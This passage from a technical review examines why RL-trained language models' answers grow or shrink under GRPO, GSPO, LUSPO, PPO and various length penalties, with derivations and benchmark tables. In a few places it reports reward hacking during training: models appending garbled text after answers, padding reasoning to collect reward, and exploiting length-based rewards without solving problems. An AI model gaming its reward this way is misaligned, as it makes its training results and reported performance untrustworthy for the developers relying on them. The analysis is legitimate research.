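Tang and colleagues eventually used both losses. After the first stage, they retrained the base model on shortened versions of its own answers, then switched to the sequence-mean loss to stop answers from growing longer again. In that second stage, the accuracy of their trillion-parameter model on AIME 2026 rose from 88.1% to 92.5%. The sequence-mean loss evidently did not keep a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning from improving.

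Practical advice also remains divided. *What Broke & Why*, published in November 2026, warns that the token average trains models to ramble, which is the opposite of Dr. GRPO's diagnosis.

### GSPO and the length hidden in an exponent

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes GRPO's average over tokens but brings the division by length back in another form. It was designed to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In place of a separate probability ratio for every token, it uses one ratio for the whole answer:

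$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta s_i=s_i\,\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),$$

so the factor $1/|o_i|$ returns through the exponent. On the first update after sampling, when $s_i=1$, GSPO's update is the same as that of GRPO with a sequence-mean loss.

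In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO.

They attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens, so it removes far more tokens from the update. They limited $s_i$ to between 0.998 and 1.0025, so a wrong answer loses its gradient once $s_i$ falls by 0.002, while a correct answer keeps its gradient until $s_i$ rises by 0.0025. More wrong answers than correct ones are therefore clipped, and the remaining update comes mostly from correct answers, for which dividing by length favours brevity. The argument is plausible, but their experiments compare whole methods and don't test it directly by comparing equal and unequal limits.

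Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the $1/|o_i|$ in the gradient. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with LUSPO averaged 3,940 tokens per answer on validation questions, compared with 2,611 with GSPO. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the averages were 11,014 and 6,757. Accuracy was also higher with LUSPO. The smaller model averaged 41.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.3% with GSPO. The larger model scored 83.6% on AIME 2024 and 76.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 76.7% and 59.2% with GSPO.

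On six benchmarks with images, LUSPO averaged 45.6%, GRPO 44.0% and GSPO 43.6%. LUSPO scored below GRPO on two of the six, although the paper describes it as consistently better.

LUSPO and Dr. GRPO make nearly the same correction: both stop dividing an answer's gradient by its length. Yet LUSPO produced longer answers than GSPO, while Dr. GRPO produced shorter ones than GRPO. Removing the division has no fixed effect on length because the division may have favoured shorter or longer answers, depending on whether correct or wrong answers dominated the updates.

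The training data can matter as much as the loss. With GSPO, the image model's answers shrank when it trained only on ViRL39K, a collection of science problems with charts and diagrams. They grew when the team added DAPO's mathematics problems, which need longer reasoning. On the combined data, LUSPO still gave longer answers than GSPO and scored higher on average, 45.9% to 43.6%. Tang and colleagues also trained their 104-billion-parameter model with GSPO and found that its answers grew little, although that run used different data and a different model.

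LUSPO does not remove another effect of the exponent. Suppose that after some updates every token of two answers has become 0.1% more likely. The geometric mean is 1.001 for both, but a 200-token answer has become 1.22 times as likely as a whole, and an 800-token answer 2.22 times as likely. As *ReSPO* (2026) points out, GSPO gives both answers the same weight even though the policy has changed much more on the long one. *ReSPO* instead applies one fixed function to the full ratio at every length. The problem arises only when the trainer reuses rollouts for several updates.

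### Models whose answers vary widely in length

The sequence-mean loss distorts token weights most when answers to the same question differ greatly in length. If a group's answers all had 800 tokens, the three losses would differ only by a constant factor. If the answers ranged from 200 to 8,000 tokens, the sequence-mean loss would give each token in the shortest answer 40 times the weight of a token in the longest.

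Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured this spread for two small models early in training. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of answer lengths by the mean. This ratio averaged 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not yet learned to write long reasoning, and 0.45 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned it from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

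Training with the sequence-mean loss was stable on one model but unstable on the base model, whose wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. DRPO, another method that averages over each answer's tokens, showed the same difference between the two models, which supports the idea that the averaging was responsible. But the two models differ in much more than the spread of their answer lengths, so the comparison cannot show that the spread was the cause.

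A failed attempt to shorten answers gives some indirect support. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and trained on only the eight shortest, a simple form of Group Filtered Policy Optimization. Answers ended up longer than with DAPO's loss on all 16. The team suspects that excluding long answers from the update also removed the penalty for long wrong ones. If so, training needs to include long wrong answers at full weight for the model to learn to avoid them.

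Which loss gave better accuracy also depended on the starting model in a larger comparison. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with groups of eight answers and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The base version learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the token-level loss, especially on hard problems. The version that Alibaba had already tuned for instruction following and reasoning did better on most datasets with the sequence-mean loss. They suggest that a tuned model already reasons stably and gains nothing from equal token weights. If tuned models generally vary less in answer length, Nohara and colleagues' measurements offer a more specific reason. This comparison of Qwen3-8B versions covers only accuracy, so it cannot show which loss produced longer answers.

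### Balancing correct and wrong answers

Equal token weights have a drawback when wrong answers are longer than correct ones, as they often are. Change the group of four so that both correct answers have 200 tokens and both wrong ones have 800. With the token-level loss, the wrong answers now hold 80% of the weight and the correct ones 20%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this sign-length coupling. For a group with $k$ correct answers, they show that the token-level objective is proportional to

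$$\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\big(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\big),$$

where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms on each side before the advantage multiplies them. With the sequence-mean loss, the two length factors disappear.

Their method, balanced aggregation, averages the loss over all tokens of the correct answers and, separately, over all tokens of the wrong ones. It then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of answers on each side. In the original group of four, where both sides have one short and one long answer, this gives the same weights as the token-level loss. In the changed group, it gives the same weights as the sequence-mean loss. Every token therefore counts equally within its side, but a side no longer gets more weight because its answers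 are longer.

*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses the same imbalance by changing the baseline. It calculates the mean and standard deviation over all the tokens in the group, so long answers count for more in the average. In the changed group, the average advantage per token is $(400-1{,}600)/2{,}000=-0.6$ and the standard deviation is 0.8. Each of the 400 tokens in correct answers then gets an advantage of $(1+0.6)/0.8=2$, and each of the 1,600 tokens in wrong answers gets $(-1+0.6)/0.8=-0.5$, so the totals are +800 and −800.

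In the Dr. GRPO derivation, equal token weights give the correct average gradient, so the imbalance is not a bias by that standard, although both papers call it one. Like a change of baseline, a surplus of negative weight does not change that average and mostly adds noise. This reasoning is exact only for the first update after sampling, but DAPO and Tang and colleagues both make 16 updates from each batch, and the surplus could do systematic harm in the later ones.

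Huang and colleagues offer the training loss as evidence of the problem. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it stayed well above zero with the token-level loss and close to zero with the other two. The positive value confirms that wrong answers were longer, but not that the imbalance harmed training. In the changed group, the token-level loss is +0.6 on the first update only because 80% of the tokens have an advantage of −1.

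Accuracy is a better test. Huang and colleagues trained two models on two mathematics datasets for 500 steps, with DAPO's other settings unchanged, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. The table shows the best accuracy during training, followed by the accuracy at the last step.

| Model and training data | Sequence-mean | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO's problems | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
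| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO's problems | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

They conclude that the token-level loss suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the sequence-mean loss suits Qwen3-1.7B. Their explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which hurts the sequence-mean loss, while Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap between correct and wrong answers, which hurts the token-level loss. They tracked both quantities during training and found the expected pattern. This conclusion also agrees with the Qwen3-8B results, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model and Qwen3-1.7B is already tuned.

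The table supports that conclusion only weakly. The token-level loss gave higher peak accuracy than the sequence-mean loss in three of the four settings, but lower accuracy at the last step in three. The losses differ more clearly in how far accuracy fell after its peak, on average 3.7 points with the token-level loss, 2.6 with the sequence-mean loss and 2.0 with balanced aggregation. Averaged over the four settings, peak accuracy differs by only 0.3 points, so anyone who keeps the best checkpoint would gain little accuracy from changing the loss.

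## Other causes of growing answer length

Answers can grow for reasons other than the way the loss averages over tokens. The reward may favour longer answers or fail to train the model to stop, and very hard training questions can lengthen answers too. Most published runs combine several of these causes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Extra tokens cost nothing

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether it took 1,000 tokens or 30,000. If more checking raises the chance of success even slightly, the model maximizes its expected reward by checking until it reaches the length limit.

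Suppose a model's first attempt uses 1,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time. Each check uses another 1,000 tokens, corrects a wrong answer 10% of the time, and makes a correct answer wrong 1% of the time. The first check then raises the success rate to $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.1=81.2\%$.

| Total length (tokens) | Success rate | Gain from one more check (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 1.20 |
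| 4,000 | 83.2% | 0.85 |
| 8,000 | 86.1% | 0.53 |
| 16,000 | 89.0% | 0.21 |
| 32,000 | 90.6% | 0.03 |

If every 1,000 tokens carried a penalty equivalent to half a point of accuracy, the model would do best to stop at 9,000 tokens. Without a penalty, the longest answer is always best, even though the second 16,000 tokens add only 1.6 points.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) describes a similar curve, where accuracy rises with length up to a point, then stays nearly flat. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes length inflation under verifiable rewards to the same incentive: models write needlessly long reasoning because this makes a correct answer slightly more likely.

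### Growth as learning

A model can also learn to solve a task by writing longer answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* using parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. They trained small language models on a mixture of short examples, which gave only the answer, and long ones, which gave the running result after every bit. The models learned the long form easily but could not learn to compute the answer in one step, so their short answers were guesses.

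Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers are long and correct, and the rest are short guesses that are right half the time. If each round of training keeps only the correct answers and the model learns to imitate them, the share of long answers becomes

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This doubles the odds of a long answer in every round. After four rounds, the share of long answers has risen from 5% to 46%, and accuracy has risen from 52.5% to 73%.

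In one experiment with 50 bits, long examples made up a quarter of the data. Accuracy, measured with the model always choosing its most probable token, rose from chance to 100%, and its answers grew from one token to 50. This happened with GRPO and with two simpler algorithms, so the growth did not depend on GRPO's formula.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K solutions after removing the reasoning from 95% of them. GRPO quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a model trained on the full solutions and made its answers longer. Accuracy and length then kept rising, and the reasoning no longer resembled the training examples. The team concludes that growth in length is a "bona fide learning phenomenon".

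That conclusion holds for these experiments, in which the long examples contained exactly the steps the model needed. For other tasks, by the same calculation, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by the success rate of long answers divided by that of short ones. In the checking example, answers with one check are right 81.2% of the time and answers without one 80%, so the ratio is 1.015 and the odds take about 47 rounds to double. If long answers are right less often than short ones, the ratio is below 1 and answers should shrink.

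Answers shrink in some runs. *LORE* (2025) reports that a model trained to judge the relevance of search results gave shorter answers as it improved, probably because the task needs only a few steps of reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, before training, longer reasoning on a given question tended to go with a lower probability of the correct answer, which could push a model towards shorter reasoning.

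### The length limit and questions already solved

If training doesn't penalize extra tokens, the length limit may determine how long answers become. Tang and colleagues compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on their 104-billion-parameter model. The higher limit made the average answer nearly twice as long but barely raised the reward. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, by contrast, accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit. Raising the limit may help more when the current limit still cuts off many answers.

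Tang and colleagues also tracked easy questions that the model answered correctly on the first attempt. Its answers to these questions kept growing, even though shorter answers had already been correct. The researchers call this "length inertia" and suggest that the model learned to write more as a safe way to collect reward.

These runs used a token-level loss, which had made answers grow in the team's comparison of losses, so the runs can't show how much of the growth came from the length limit or the reward. The reward also had a fixed maximum for each answer, so it did not accumulate with length.

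Training on hard questions may also lengthen answers to questions the model already solves. When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are all zero, so GRPO does not directly change the length of those answers. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so if checking its work increases reward on hard questions, it can start checking more on easy ones too, and no reward gradient from the solved questions opposes this. The sample may also have changed as the model improved. If it began to answer harder questions correctly at the first attempt, the average length of its correct first attempts could have risen even if the length of its answers to each question had stayed the same.

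### Rewards that let answers run on

A reward can also lengthen answers if it doesn't teach the model to stop. The first format rule that Tang and colleagues tried required only tags around the reasoning. Answers grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the team found that the model kept adding garbled text after its answer. A stricter rule also required tags around the final answer, followed directly by the end marker. Only answers that ended properly could then earn a reward, and the rapid growth stopped.

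GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which would help garbled text to spread. If a correct answer contains 500 useful tokens followed by 3,500 garbled ones, GRPO reinforces all 4,000. This happens with either a sequence-mean or a token-level loss, because the choice between them changes the weight of the whole answer but not how that weight is divided among its tokens.

Other rewards favour longer answers more directly. The audio study's own method scored the reasoning against a rubric and penalised length. Without the penalty, answers grew until training became unstable, with no matching gain in correctness. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models also exploited rewards designed to encourage longer and more complex reasoning.

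### Hard questions and the critic in PPO

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues argue that answers grow mainly because models fail at hard questions and receive negative rewards. Their main argument is about PPO and depends on $\lambda$, the parameter that sets how much PPO relies on its critic.

Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction at token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, and let $R$ be the difference between the final reward and the critic's last prediction. PPO computes each token's advantage from the later changes in the prediction:

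$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l},$$

where $\delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t$ before the last token and $\delta_{T-1}=R$ at the last one. If the predictions hardly change along the answer, a token $k$ places before the end has an advantage of about $\lambda^kR$. With the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of $R$. In a long answer, the advantages add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)=20R$, however long it is.

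Many PPO programs then divide by the number of tokens, which makes the loss roughly $-20R/T$. For a wrong answer with $R=-0.5$, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. With $\lambda=1$, every token receives the full $R$ and the average no longer depends on length, but errors in the critic's predictions can then add up along the answer.

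The dependence on $T$ comes from dividing by length, so this cause is not fully separate from the averaging of the loss. A smaller loss also doesn't by itself make the model write more, because the updates change token probabilities and not $T$ directly. A value of $\lambda$ below 1 may lengthen answers more directly, because it puts almost all of the penalty for a wrong answer on the last few dozen tokens, including the end marker. Training then makes the model less likely to stop there but barely changes how likely it is to continue at earlier tokens.

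To test their argument, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. Answers grew longer as the loss fell. This correlation is weak evidence that the loss caused the growth, because dividing by a larger $T$ lowers the loss regardless of why the answers grew. But the experiment does show that answers can grow longer even when none of them is correct.

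On four unsolvable problems, by contrast, GRPO's advantages were all zero and answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The team suggests that this happened because shorter answers incur a smaller KL penalty. That explanation is doubtful for the standard formula, which averages the penalty over each answer's tokens.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) report the opposite of what the PPO argument predicts. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with $\lambda=0.95$ and a reward of −1 for wrong answers, and its answers became much shorter. They traced this to the critic, which had started as a copy of a reward model and gave low scores to unfinished answers. Its predictions therefore rose as each answer progressed, which gave early tokens positive advantages and favored shorter answers. Training the critic on the model's own answers beforehand stopped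 the collapse. *VAPO* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and uses the same remedy.

Small errors in the critic can reverse the predicted effect. In a 10,000-token answer with $R=-0.5$, predictions that rise by 0.00005 per token, or 0.5 over the whole answer, are enough to cancel the reward's contribution to the average advantage. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains that with a fixed $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage estimates for early tokens in longer answers depend more on the critic and less on the outcome. It describes a remedy that moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 as answers grow. The effect of negative rewards on length under PPO therefore depends on both $\lambda$ and the critic's accuracy.

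Training on hard questions can also lengthen answers under GRPO. In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained an image-reading model on geometry questions of different difficulty. Training only on hard questions made answers much longer but improved accuracy only slightly, while training only on easy ones made answers shorter and more accurate. This matches the predicted effect of the sequence-mean loss, which is also the team's explanation. Hard questions may also need longer reasoning, but then one would expect a larger gain in accuracy.

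### Shortening answers with eight problems

If failure lengthens answers, training on problems that a model can sometimes solve should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues propose training in two phases, first on hard problems to improve reasoning and then on solvable ones to make it concise. They tested the second phase with PPO and only eight problems from MATH, on two models that already wrote long reasoning. The table gives results before and after this training.

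| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B length (tokens) | 7B accuracy | 7B length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

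On the mathematics benchmarks, the models' answers became 37% to 63% shorter, and accuracy fell in all six comparisons, but only by one to three points. The paper describes accuracy as preserved or improved, which is true of the average over all four benchmarks but not of mathematics. The average rose because accuracy improved on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Some of that gain may have come from the models learning to put the answer in the required box, since answers without one received the lowest reward.

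Because the second phase worked with very little data, much of the original length was evidently unnecessary. But the experiment does not show that failure caused that length. The two models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the team did not put either model through both phases.

### Why wrong answers are longer

Wrong answers are often much longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that, before the extra training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens on correct MATH-500 answers and 11,519 on wrong ones. They interpret such gaps as evidence that concise reasoning goes with accuracy. But harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, which would produce a gap even if length had no effect on accuracy.

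Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The model gives 2,000-token answers to the easy ones and gets 90% right, and 10,000-token answers to the hard ones and gets 20% right. Length makes no difference to accuracy on either kind. Yet correct answers average about 3,450 tokens and wrong ones about 9,110, because most of the wrong answers are to hard questions. Truncation widens the gap, because an answer cut off at the limit is as long as possible and usually has no final result.

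Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed this confusion by comparing answers to the same question. They sampled many answers from each of 25 models and paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Another language model judged whether the plans matched. In one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across all answers but almost disappeared within the pairs.

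On MATH-500, the longer answers from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 0. For five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate. When longer answers did better, the extra text more often contained checks, such as substituting a result back into the problem. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference. In a separate experiment, padding a concise solution with text that contained no reasoning gave little or no benefit.

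These comparisons show that extra words add little to a fixed plan. They do not test one of the main ways long reasoning could help, by letting a model abandon a failing plan and try another.

### Whether training for longer answers helps

Comparisons between models trained to write at different lengths include the effects of changes of plan. Nohara and colleagues trained several versions of each of three models, varying the strength of the penalty for long answers. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. The best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one, or slightly better.

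Longer reasoning still made the most common answer among many samples correct on more problems, even when the average sample was no more accurate. For example, suppose a model with short answers is right 90% of the time on one problem and 40% on another, where it gives the same wrong answer half the time. A model with longer answers might be right 70% of the time on the first and 50% on the second, with its mistakes spread across different answers. Average accuracy falls from 65% to 60%, but the most common answer is now correct on both problems.

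Nohara and colleagues attribute the fall in single-answer accuracy to this kind of scatter. Truncation might also contribute. Training capped answers at about 16,000 tokens, so a model whose answers averaged over 12,000 probably reached the cap often. If the tests used a similar limit, unfinished answers would lower average accuracy without necessarily changing the most common answer.

Two other experiments found that much of the growth was unnecessary. Li and colleagues compared plain GRPO with a version that gave shorter correct answers more reward. After 800 steps, plain GRPO scored 41.0% on AIME 2024 with 12,885 tokens per answer, and the modified version scored 44.0% with 8,760. Xiao and colleagues gave longer correct answers more reward in one run and shorter ones more reward in another. This changed answer length greatly but had little effect on accuracy.

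However, very short answers can have drawbacks. In a later training stage, Tang and colleagues taught their trillion-parameter model to answer at one of three lengths, depending on its instructions.

| Average length (tokens) | AIME 2026 accuracy | HMMT February 2026 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

HMMT, another mathematics contest for secondary-school students, was harder for the model. The increase from about 2,400 to 8,100 tokens added more than 20 points on both contests. A further increase to over 20,000 tokens added only 0.6 points on AIME but 4.3 on HMMT, so the length at which extra reasoning stops helping depends on how difficult the questions are. For a model that starts with short answers, early growth in answer length may therefore be useful even if most of the later growth is not.

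## What happens when short answers are rewarded

Many teams lower the reward for longer answers. This shortens answers, often by a quarter to a half with little or no loss of accuracy. But GRPO scores each answer only against the others in its group, so a small preference for brevity can become the whole training signal. Some models trained this way have ended up producing almost no reasoning, and others appear to guess their answers.

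### Answers that reach the length limit

Every training run sets a maximum answer length, so it needs a rule for answers that are cut off at that limit. The simplest rule scores them as wrong. *DAPO* argues that this can penalize sound reasoning for being long, which adds noise to the reward. The team first tried masking, which leaves truncated answers out of the loss. This made training more stable and improved accuracy.

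Masking a truncated answer has the same effect on that answer as giving it an advantage of zero. Suppose 40% of a group's answers are correct, and one attempt would have only a 10% chance of being correct if it finished. Finishing would give it a negative advantage on average, while reaching the length limit would give it zero. Masking alone therefore slightly encourages the model to keep writing when it is failing.

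DAPO also penalises answers that come close to the limit, which is 20,480 tokens. For an answer of $|o|$ tokens, the trainer adds this term to the reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |o|\le 16{,}384\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|o|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384<|o|\le 20{,}480\end{cases}$$

DAPO scores correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so after the length penalty a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5. A correct answer at the length limit gets 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The penalty discourages only extreme lengths, so it doesn't lower the score of a 12,000-token answer to an easy question.

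Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a rule that withheld the reward from correct answers above a fixed length. Lowering this limit saves more tokens but reduces accuracy on hard problems. After 800 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 41.0% with plain GRPO, 34.8% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and 32.5% with a limit of 4,000. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy stayed within a point of plain GRPO's 87.2%, although answers were a quarter to a half as long.

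### Comparing lengths within a group

Other designs compare an answer's length with the rest of its group, so that the allowance adapts to the question. One of the best known comes from Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As Li and colleagues write it, the length term for rollout $i$ is

$$S_i=0.5-\frac{|o_i|-|o|_{\min}}{|o|_{\max}-|o|_{\min}},$$

where $|o|_{\min}$ and $|o|_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The trainer multiplies $S_i$ by a weight and adds it to the reward of a correct answer. A wrong answer receives it only if it is negative, so wrong answers can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

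Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, change only the reward for correct answers:

$$R_i=\exp(-\alpha z_i),\qquad z_i=\frac{|o_i|-m}{s},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average gets 0.951 and one that much shorter gets 1.051.

Li and colleagues' own method, GR3, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

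$$R_i'=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,|o_i|/\overline{|o|}}.$$

Here $\overline{|o|}$ is the average length of the answers in the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.33 for mathematics. A correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

The table applies the three formulas to a group of four.

| Answer | Kimi k1.5 length term | GRPO-LEAD reward | GR3 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
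| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.50 | 1.051 | 0.883 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | −0.17 | 0.951 | 0.716 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Only Kimi's formula gives the two wrong answers different rewards. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, the model learns only from this difference, which makes long attempts less likely. When Li and colleagues tried the formula with GRPO, training collapsed. They think this happened because a model can raise such a reward without solving anything.

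The paper presents multiplication as the remedy, but it isn't essential when rewards are 1 and 0. The appendix shows that adding a length term only to correct answers is equivalent in that case. The essential requirement is that wrong answers get no credit for length. Multiplication is more useful for graded rewards, which have no clear line between success and failure.

### When every answer is correct

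When every answer in a group is correct, a length reward creates advantages that would otherwise be zero, and they depend only on length. For example, if four correct answers have 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens, rewarding short answers gives the 3,000-token answer the highest advantage and the 8,000-token answer the lowest.

| Length (tokens) | GRPO-LEAD reward, $\alpha=0.05$ | GRPO-LEAD advantage, $\alpha=0.05$ | GRPO-LEAD advantage, $\alpha=0.005$ | GR3 advantage, $\alpha=0.33$ |
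|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.055 | +1.09 | +1.07 | +1.15 |
| 4,000 | 1.027 | +0.53 | +0.53 | +0.50 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| 8,000 | 0.923 | −1.59 | −1.60 | −1.56 |

The longest answer is correct, and its reward is only slightly below the others. Yet GRPO gives it a more negative advantage than the −1 that a wrong answer gets in an evenly split group. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller barely changes this advantage.

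The cause is the division by the standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling of the rewards. For small $\alpha$, the reward $\exp(-\alpha z_i)$ is close to $1-\alpha z_i$. The group's mean reward is then about 1 and its standard deviation about $\alpha$, so

$$\hat A_i\approx\frac{(1-\alpha z_i)-1}{\alpha}=-z_i.$$

Dr. GRPO does not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the four advantages at $\alpha=0.05$ would lie between −0.08 and +0.05, and $\alpha$ would control the strength of the penalty, as its designers intended.

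If even one answer in a group is wrong, $\alpha$ affects whether the longer correct answers get negative advantages. For example, if 15 of 16 answers are correct and $\alpha=0.05$, a correct answer gets a negative advantage only if it is more than about 1.25 standard deviations longer than the average correct answer. With $\alpha=0.01$, no correct answer gets one. Li and colleagues argue that when most of a group is correct, the longer correct answers must get negative advantages however small $\alpha$ is, but this is strictly true only when the whole group is correct. GR3 discards entirely correct groups during training.

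Li and colleagues' test of a related reward, from Arora and Zanette, fits this calculation. That reward subtracts a penalty from each correct answer's score, based on how many standard deviations the answer's length is above or below the group's average. Li and colleagues tried it with two weights, one 20 times the other.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 length (tokens) | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length (tokens) |
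|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Length penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Length penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |

Even the smaller weight shortened MATH-500 answers by more than three-quarters, almost as much as the larger one did. Accuracy fell on these fairly easy problems but held up on the harder AIME. In one example, the model skipped the intermediate steps of a simple rotation problem and gave a wrong one-line answer.

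Li and colleagues attribute the damage to measuring length in standard deviations. Answers to an easy question tend to have similar lengths, so a difference of a few tokens can count as a large deviation. GR3 avoids this by dividing by the average length instead. But in an all-correct group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards brings the problem back, as the last column of the earlier table shows. GR3 prevents this by discarding the group.

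### Training runs that collapse

A length penalty can work well for a while and then reduce a model's accuracy. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty very similar to Arora and Zanette's. Correct answers scored between 0.8 and 1 depending on length, and wrong answers scored 0, so the reward never favoured a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Accuracy still began to fall after about 40 steps.

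GRPO-λ ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers. It applies the length penalty only to the top 20% of groups and scores answers in the other groups only on correctness.

| Model | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 length (tokens) | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.9% | 74.1% | 15,326 | 95.4% | 2,370 |
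| Plain GRPO | 82.3% | 72.7% | 15,154 | 95.8% | 2,355 |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 81.9% | 71.9% | 9,266 | 95.4% | 1,323 |
| Length penalty, after the collapse | 68.5% | 32.1% | 2,037 | 94.6% | 250 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 74.4% | 8,714 | 95.5% | 1,114 |

After the collapse, answers were about a tenth of their original length. Accuracy fell by less than a point on GSM8K's school-level word problems but by more than half on AIME, so a developer who tested only on easy questions might have considered the run a success.

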